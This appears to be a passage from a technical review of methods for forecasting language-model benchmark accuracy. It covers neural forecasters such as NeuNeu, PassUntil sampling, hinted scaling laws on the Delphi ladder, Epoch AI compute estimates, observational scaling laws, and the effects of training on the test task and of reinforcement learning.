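If benchmarks follow so many patterns, a neural network could learn them from past training runs. Hu and colleagues used such a network, called NeuNeu, to forecast the rest of a training run. It learned from 144 DataDecide runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It receives the accuracies so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Each forecast comes with an uncertainty range.

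The test runs included new random seeds, a new training dataset and models with up to 12 billion parameters. On 66 tasks, the mean error over the last 80% of each run was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss.

The 66 tasks appear to be the 57 subjects of MMLU plus nine other benchmarks, since weighting the published errors that way reproduces both averages. If MMLU counts as one benchmark out of ten, NeuNeu's error is 1.8 points and the logistic curves' is 3.6, so NeuNeu's lead doesn't depend on the weighting. But on MMLU, the logistic curves did only slightly better than always predicting each task's average accuracy in the training data, with an error of 3.6 points compared with 3.9.

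The comparison gave each method an advantage. The logistic curves received the model's actual loss at the later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But each task had one curve for all training runs, with no adjustment for the accuracy already observed in the run being forecast. If a model was consistently three points above the curve, the logistic forecast would be three points too low, whereas the accuracies given to NeuNeu reflected that gap from the start.

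A version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from a flexible model of the accuracy curve. The early scores weren't enough on their own, since an existing network for forecasting learning curves in general also received them and did only about as well as the logistic curves.

Because NeuNeu doesn't assume a formula for the curve, it can forecast one that dips or levels off. Its 80% uncertainty ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. It picked the better of two training runs in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

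NeuNeu can also forecast accuracy on tasks that were not in its training data. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 randomly chosen tasks, the error on them was slightly lower than before. But a random choice of 13 tasks would include about 11 MMLU subjects on average, and the training data still contained dozens of similar subjects, so this test was much easier than forecasting a new kind of benchmark.

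A logistic describes the curve with a few parameters that people can check, including a midpoint and a ceiling. An implausible value for either is a warning, like the 152% ceiling that the broken law gave for GSM8K. NeuNeu's 19.5 million parameters cannot be checked this way. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, and accuracy may behave differently on tasks where the model writes its own answers.

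NeuNeu's most important limit is that it forecasts only training runs that have already begun. Predicting the end of a run from its first fifth is a fivefold extrapolation in compute for a model of fixed size. A developer could use such a forecast to stop a disappointing run early, but would already have used 20% of the run's compute. The forecast cannot replace one from smaller models for deciding whether to start the run.

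## What can be predicted while small models still score at chance?

Forecasts from small models would be most useful on hard benchmarks, but those are the ones on which small models score at or near chance. Such scores barely constrain a fitted curve. Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 open questions follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, and that a forecaster has models trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. The table gives the expected number of correct answers under two possible curves:

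| Training compute (FLOPs) | Midpoint 10²², steepness 2.5 | Midpoint 10²⁵, steepness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10²³ | 924 | 119 |

For the three small models, the two curves never differ by more than about two correct answers. At 10²³ FLOPs, one predicts 92% accuracy and the other 12%. With four-option questions, the small models' scores are even less informative, because the random error from guessing is roughly ten times the largest gap between the curves.

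Real forecasts can miss by as much. *Hinted Scaling Laws* fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the model with 32 billion parameters would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* popularised the term emergence in 2022, and much of the debate since has been about whether the choice of metric causes the jumps. Whether or not it does, a developer who needs to know the actual accuracy still has to forecast it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this problem emergence prediction in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. The task is to find the scale at which accuracy will start to rise, using only models that still score at chance.

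### Random seeds

Two training runs with the same model size, data and settings can still differ in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models solving most of the test sums and others almost none.

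As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. A ladder with one model per size could therefore show either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds. Some models were too small to succeed with any seed. Those with a single layer never learned to handle the longer sums, however wide they were.

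When scores cluster like this, it would be more useful to forecast the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run than to forecast the average score. If 30% of runs at some size score 80% and the rest score zero, the average is 24%, but no run scores close to that.

The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens, so strict scoring did not cause them.

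Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 80 different seeds. They then trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero and others 25% or more. When the questions made up more than 20%, every copy scored at about chance or better. Every copy of a larger 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored at about chance or better on the 10% mixture.

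A score near zero is well below chance, so the failed copies had not learned to reply with a letter. The experiment is therefore mostly about the answer format, and resetting two layers is only a rough substitute for a new training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies ordinary training, using ten seeds each of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

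All of these models are small. If larger models succeed almost every time, as in the addition experiment, luck will affect the target model less than the small models used to predict its performance.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

For questions with written answers, a model may score zero only because it had too few attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a method they called PassUntil, which samples answers to each question until r of them are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

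They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, always on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then fitted −log of the pass rate as a power law in the number of parameters. This is the same shape as the Apple law, since compute depends only on model size when the ratio is fixed. Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted the pass rate of the largest model in two ways: by fitting the average pass rate, and by fitting each question separately. For questions with too few successes, they also used the loss on the reference answer. All figures are percentages:

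| Benchmark | Actual pass rate | Forecast from average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The paper's headline result is a relative error of 0.05% on the first row. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the same method's relative errors on the other rows ranged from 1.7% to 19%. The extrapolation was also short, to about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest model. The last two rows are more impressive, because a model with a pass rate of 0.3% would usually score zero on a hundred-question test.

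Estimates based on one or two successes are too high on average. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the estimate r/K averages about 0.7% with r = 1 and 0.2% with r = 2. The larger model's measured pass rate presumably has a similar bias, so the two biases may partly cancel when the models are compared.

The main drawback is the number of samples required. At a success rate of one in 100,000, each model needs 100,000 attempts per question, on average, to succeed once. The method also doesn't work for multiple choice, where random guessing soon produces a correct answer.

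Even precise measurements may not extrapolate. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved faster than the fitted law predicted as the models grew. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit.

Multi-step reasoning would not explain the acceleration. They proved that if the success rate on each step follows the law, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the law, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. They suggest instead that a model can have several methods of solving a task, and that one that starts badly but improves faster eventually takes over. A formula with two such methods fit the data well, but they did not look for the methods inside the models. If the explanation is right, small models'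 success rates may reflect a method that larger models no longer rely on.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes accuracy start to rise in weaker models, and using more examples moves the starting point further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift and worked backwards to a model without fine-tuning. They describe accuracy as flat and then rising in a straight line:

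Q = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, B the score before the rise, A the slope, and E the loss at which the rise begins. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

They fitted all the constants together, using checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on different amounts of data. To predict where the rise begins without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of worked examples in the ordinary prompt. They checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

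The predicted starting points were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. With the better checkpoints left out, the start of the rise could still be predicted from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times on the grammar test CoLA, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

A forecast counted as a success if it was off by no more than 0.1 in loss. This is generous, because with the corrected Chinchilla constants, lowering the loss from 2.17 to 2.07 takes about six times as much compute. The figure for OpenLLaMA will be different, but a forecast could pass this test and still misjudge the required compute severalfold. However, many of the errors were well below 0.1.

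The method needs task data and many fine-tuning runs. It is meant to predict when accuracy will start to rise, not how high it will go. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and evaluated on its validation questions.

They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that accuracy would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test this prediction because there was no larger Llama 2 model.

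### Measures that improve before accuracy

A forecaster can also track a metric that improves before accuracy does, such as the loss on the correct answer. Changing the question format sometimes also helps. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a competition on evaluating models early in training, includes a version of MMLU that replaces lettered answer choices with text completion to get a clearer signal from small models.

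Patel and colleagues built 80 measures from solutions written by experts or stronger models. They run the model over a solution and compare its predictions with each token that the expert wrote, without asking the model to generate anything. Each measure is a weighted average over the tokens:

Φ = Σₜ wₜmₜ / Σₜ wₜ

Here mₜ is one of ten statistics for token t, such as its loss or whether it is among the model's five most probable tokens. The weight wₜ follows one of eight schemes, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to positions where the model's prediction is uncertain.

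They tested the measures on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on general loss and 5.5 for one based on training steps. But the new measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on training steps was almost exactly right.

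The comparison seems to use each measure's actual value at the final checkpoint, which a forecaster would also have to predict. It also doesn't show that the approach works when models still score at chance, because accuracy on benchmarks like HellaSwag was already improving in the early checkpoints. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures about fourfold, with errors of around 3% of each measure's range, but did not extrapolate accuracy.

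Such measures may be more useful for choosing between training datasets. With tiny models using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, the best measure ranked more than 85% of pairs of DataDecide datasets in the right order. That measure was the best of 80 on the same datasets, so a developer who had to choose one in advance could do worse.

### Delphi and outside models

A soft metric still has to be converted to accuracy, and a ladder whose models all score at chance provides no data for this second stage. The Marin Community, which develops language models openly, used outside models for this stage. Its Delphi ladder, released in 2026, runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens.

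Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance on benchmarks such as MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The ladder is therefore useful only for the first stage, predicting the soft metric from compute.

The Marin Community registered its loss forecast before training the largest model, using 300 times less compute than that run, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Marin forecast had an average error of 0.018 on seven runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOPs that were left out of the fit. If the losses were between 2 and 3, that is 0.6% to 0.9%, so the forecast for the largest model was more accurate than average. An ordinary fit of the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs had an average error of 0.149, about eight times the Marin forecast's.

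Accuracy was harder to forecast in the Stanford team's re-test on GSM8K, where the largest Delphi model scores about 26%. When the team fitted both stages to the ladder alone, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero, with an error of 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven outside models gave a good second-stage curve. But when the team left out many of the larger Delphi models, the forecasts of both the soft metric and accuracy were poor.

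The target's position on the curve made this worse, because a sigmoid from 0 to 100% already has about three quarters of its maximum slope at 26%. The method also requires outside models that are better than the target at the task, and a developer training the world's most capable model would not have any.

### Hints as a substitute for scale

The Stanford team's own solution is to make the benchmark easier by an adjustable amount. Small models then score above zero, and one curve can describe the effects of both compute and help. The hint level, H, is zero for the original benchmark. There are three kinds of hint:

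- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. H is the fraction of the solution shown.
- **Masking** shows the solution with randomly chosen words hidden. H is the fraction of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model being tested.

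The solutions used for truncation and masking leave out the final answer, so that a model cannot simply copy it.

The joint formula for accuracy is

Q = max(F, L + (U − L) · σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here L and U are the lower and upper limits of the logistic curve, and F is a floor for models that cannot yet do the task. The constant β₁ is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, β₂ is the effect of hints, and β₃ sets the position of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

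An example with made-up numbers shows why hints help. Take limits of 0 and 100%, no floor, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 10 and β₃ = −47:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.6 | H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.09% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A forecaster with only the two smaller models could not reliably measure their scores without a hint, but could estimate the formula's coefficients from their scores with hints. At H = 0.6, the log-odds rise from −3 to −1 between the two models, so β₁ is 2. For the larger one, the log-odds rise from −1 to 1 when H goes from 0.6 to 0.8, so β₂ is 10. These scores also give β₃ = −47, so the formula predicts 26.9% accuracy at 10²³ FLOPs without a hint.

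The calculation assumes that compute has the same effect at every hint level. If the log-odds without hints rose by only 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁰ FLOPs, the true accuracy at 10²³ FLOPs would be 7.6%, and the forecast would be 19 points too high. In the Stanford data, the assumption was fairly accurate for most models, but with masking it was less accurate for Delphi models near the floor.

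A hint must also help better models more. As a control, the team replaced the model's answer with the correct one a fraction H of the time, which makes accuracy H + (1 − H)Q, where Q is the model's original accuracy. At each hint level, all models that score zero without help then get the same score, so the scores don't show which model is closer to solving the task. The team proved that this holds for any hint whose effect depends only on a model's original score.

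### How accurate are the hinted forecasts?

The Stanford team tested Delphi on GSM8K and four families of released models on AIME or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. For most tests, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. They compared this average with a standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores.

The hinted forecast for the largest model was closer than the standard sigmoid's in 17 of 19 comparisons, and hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The 19 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only five combinations of family and benchmark, with different numbers of models in the fit. The standard sigmoid is also a weak baseline. It has no floor, so several scores at 1% or 2% can distort its slope.

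On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, forecasts were much too low with masking hints alone and much too high with truncation hints alone. Their average was good only because these errors cancelled. Many of the smaller models also made little use of the hints. No model below 10²² FLOPs scored above 12% under truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole solution up to the answer.

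Logit mixing worked better on this ladder. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses the same tokenizer as Delphi and had the full solution in its prompt. The hinted law, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

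This is a thousandfold extrapolation from models that scored between 0.5% and 2% without hints. Over nine choices of fitting data, logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points and a maximum error of 6.6.

The result depended on averaging over random seeds. The original ladder had only one model at most levels of compute, so the team trained more and used three seeds at every level below 10²³ FLOPs. With the original models alone, the mean error was 10.2 points. The target model still has only one seed, so it is unclear how much luck affected its score of 25.9%.

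Hints can also help rank models that are almost equally weak. The team chose seven models with AIME scores between 0.06% and 0.81% and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One attempt per problem with truncation hints recovered that order about as well as five attempts without hints.

### What hinting requires

Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the Stanford team had leading models write the solutions and kept only the questions those models could solve. If no existing model could solve a benchmark's problems, people would have to write the solutions.

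Logit mixing needs a stronger teacher with the same tokenizer, and a poorly matched teacher can give misleading results. When the team used a larger Qwen2.5 model as the teacher for its own family, small models sometimes beat bigger ones at the same hint level because they were less confident in their predictions, which gave the teacher more influence. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the error on the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team devised this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

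Evaluation also takes more work than usual. For logit mixing, the team sampled 32 answers to each of 256 problems at each of 29 hint levels, or about 240,000 answers per model. PassUntil could need 25 million answers on the same problems if the model almost never succeeded.

Delphi is the only true ladder in the study. The other four families contain models further trained to follow instructions, and the models within a family may differ in training recipe as well as size. The thousandfold forecast therefore rests on one ladder, one benchmark and one target model.

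## Does compute predict accuracy across models from different developers?

The models in a ladder share one recipe, so they differ mainly in scale. Outside forecasters rarely have a ladder, so they work from the published scores of models that different developers trained on different data with different methods. They often have to estimate each model's training compute as well.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, the usual 6ND formula is enough if the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training data. Otherwise, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, typically 30% to 50%. The 90% confidence range is a factor of 3 in each direction for well-documented models,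 10 for less certain estimates and about 31 for speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4.

Errors of this size can change predicted accuracy substantially. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic curve in log10 compute with a steepness of 1, and a model's true compute puts it at 50%. Overestimating compute by a factor of 3 raises the prediction to 62%, a factor of 10 raises it to 73%, and a factor of 31 raises it to 82%. Random errors also make a fitted curve too flat, because they scatter models of similar ability along the compute axis.

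For some models with few published details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, by finding the compute at which a curve fitted to other models reaches the same scores. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of compute and accuracy, because they already partly assume the relationship being studied. But leaving models out can also distort the results. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports trends that exclude many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

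Even an exact compute figure for a model's own training run can be misleading. A small model trained to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, benefits from the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute.

### Early back-tests

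David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) tested compute as a predictor of accuracy on 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. The models' training compute spanned five orders of magnitude.

Owen first corrected for the split between parameters and tokens. He estimated each model's loss from a scaling law, then calculated how much compute an optimally split training run would need to reach the same loss. The imaginary model from earlier, with 1 billion parameters and 980 billion tokens, used 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the fit would use this lower figure. The correction doesn't account for differences in data quality or post-training (any training after pretraining, the initial stage of predicting ordinary text).

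Owen then fitted sigmoids to predict accuracy from the adjusted compute. To back-test them, he fitted each curve to the weaker models only and compared its predictions with the stronger models' scores. For overall benchmark scores, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with larger increases. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder had an average error of about four points at 80 and 200 times the compute, though on different benchmarks.

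Scores on individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict than the overall scores. The error was below 10% on more than half of the tasks but much larger on some, particularly multiple-choice ones. The forecasts were still clearly better than always predicting a task's average score.

Averaging over tasks, like averaging over questions, helps because independent errors largely cancel. But if a better recipe adds 5 points on every task, averaging doesn't remove those 5 points. Such shared errors are a much bigger problem across developers than within a ladder.

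All of these models date from mid-2023 or earlier, when pretraining accounted for nearly all training compute. The error may therefore be larger than 6 points for current models.

### Capability scores in place of compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, let each model family convert compute into ability at its own rate. A family is a set of models of different sizes with the same recipe, such as Llama 2. For accuracy, their approach comes down to three equations:

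Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

Q ≈ h · σ(β · S + α)

Here S is a short list of a model's capability scores, Bᵢ is its score on ordinary benchmark i, and Q is its accuracy on the task of interest. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between model families, while γᵢ, β, α and the upper limit h are the same for every family. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the last equation has the same logistic form as Owen's curve, with capabilities in place of scale.

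Ruan and colleagues calculated the capability scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. They used eight benchmarks and 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families. The first combination was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third emphasised programming, and all three together explained about 97%. Within most families, models' scores on the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

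Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a single capability S depends on training compute C (in FLOPs) as S = log₁₀ C − 22 in family A and S = log₁₀ C − 21 in family B. Accuracy on some task is σ(2(S − 1)) in both families, where σ is the logistic function. At 10²³ FLOPs, the model from A scores 50% and the one from B scores 88%, so no single curve from compute to accuracy can fit both families, although a single curve from capability to accuracy does. A model from B trained with 10²² FLOPs is as capable as one from A trained with 10²³. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of equivalence to express a model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

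The main tests used curves fitted to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8 × 10²² FLOPs, to predict the accuracy of 30 models above that limit. They covered four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had described as emergent. Capability scores predicted accuracy much better than compute did. For two arithmetic tasks, the compute limit was cut to a quarter because too many models below the original limit already scored close to 100%.

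They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks were again accurate. Predictions for two benchmarks of AI agents were accurate too, but they were tested on only two held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, for one benchmark and only GPT-4 for the other.

These tests are easier than forecasting a model's accuracy before it is trained, because each held-out model's capability scores came from its own results on the eight ordinary benchmarks. They show that a model's accuracy on one task can be predicted from its accuracy on others, which is useful when the task is expensive to run. Forecasting an untrained model's accuracy would first mean predicting its capability scores from compute. That requires other models from the same family, and most families have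 only three to five sizes.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues reduce capability to a single number, which lets them include models with many missing scores. Their formula is

Q = σ(s_b(A_m − D_b))

where A_m is the ability of model m, and D_b and s_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b, much as in item response theory. The data contain 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models took both tests. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

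The fit doesn't use compute, yet ability rose roughly linearly with log compute within each of three generations of Llama models. A tenfold increase in compute raised ability by 0.28 to 0.46 units, depending on the generation. The relationship shifted between generations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold per year, although their estimates for the three generations ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. At sixfold per year, a curve that predicts ability from compute would be off by a factor of 36 in compute after two years.

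Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Averages hide the mix of questions behind them, such as the easy and hard groups in the earlier example. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any model's answers. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because most models still score near the bottom of the curve.

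A single ability number also misses specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to estimate uncertainty better, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

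### Training on the test task

Some of the differences between families come from training on the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, which doesn't have to include the test questions themselves. For example, developers may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data or choose the data that give the best benchmark results.

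They compared 56 base models using the formula

Q = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the chance level, c is the log compute at which accuracy starts to rise, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The constant θ is therefore the gap between newer and older models at equal compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same exercises and measured the gap again. For multiple choice, these were about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the size of the gap in percentage points:

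| Benchmark and format | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, lettered | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |

The newer models' lead on multiple-choice benchmarks appeared only in the lettered format. If the newer models had memorised the questions or known more, they should also have led in the cloze format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the lead by fine-tuning older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than untuned copies.

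Fine-tuning also made accuracy easier to predict from compute. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Accuracy also began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs instead of 1.3 × 10²². A forecaster who can fine-tune all the models can therefore remove much of the scatter between developers, but the resulting forecast is for accuracy after the same fine-tuning. To predict the score a developer will publish, the forecaster would also need to know how much the developer had trained the new model for the test task.

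### The highest accuracy for a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what accuracy the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than predicting the accuracy of any particular recipe. They use about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and results from 2,400 models that they tested themselves, with releases from 2022 to 2026.

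For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid in log compute to the 98th percentile of the scores, so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score at or below it. An ordinary fit would follow the average instead. To raise the curve, their fitting procedure penalises a model above it about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next:

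| Benchmark | 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOPs, all periods | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some |
| BBH | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 53.9% | Most |
| MuSR (reasoning about long texts) | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Little |

On the four benchmarks with little change, the share of later models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure is lenient for two reasons. The share cannot exceed 100%, so even a curve that is far too high misses by at most two points. And a share of 96% means that twice as many models as intended are above the curve. A second measure, which accounts for each model's distance from the curve, was also stable on these benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid did 21%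 better on this measure than a flat line that ignored compute.

The comparisons between periods also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so they tested whether the curves stayed valid over time but not forecasts for larger models.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the period their data covered, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Base models were already close to the upper curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, which suggests that post-training has improved mathematics and instruction-following more than knowledge.

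They also repeated Ruan and colleagues' principal component analysis. Three combinations of scores again explained almost all the variation, about 95%, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. Compute may therefore predict a model's general ability better than its particular strengths.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Since 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and have let them write long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 at a high thinking setting. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

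Adding the two kinds of training compute together hides most of this effect. Suppose a model uses 10²⁵ FLOPs for pretraining and 10²³ for reinforcement learning. Tripling the reinforcement learning raises the total by only 2%, so a logistic curve in total compute with a steepness of 1 predicts an increase from 50% to 50.2%. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. On the same curve, a gain that large would raise accuracy to about 62%.

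According to the same analysis, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 at its high thinking setting scored 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' ability scale. At the average rate for the Llama families, a gain that large would take about 28 times as much training compute.

Even if training compute were known exactly, a formula based only on it could not account for thinking time. The same trained model can score differently when it has more time to reason, but the formula would predict the same score in both cases. Forecasters need to specify the thinking budget, just as they specify the number of attempts for pass@k.

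Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve for progress over time on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, although it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It came from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

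These trends are measured against release date, not compute. Reinforcement learning, thinking time and written-out reasoning all increased over the same months, so the analysis cannot separate their effects. The analysis still gives forecasters a reason to fit reasoning models separately.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which chess models with 20 to 680 million parameters were trained with different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. When a model had one attempt at each puzzle, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute. When it had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped less, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. If language models behave similarly, the best way to divide their training compute will also depend on the number of attempts.

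Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may also be practice with the test format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, examined versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model with reinforcement learning, first on one question with its correct answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers. The second stage rewarded answers that matched the model's most common answer to the same question.

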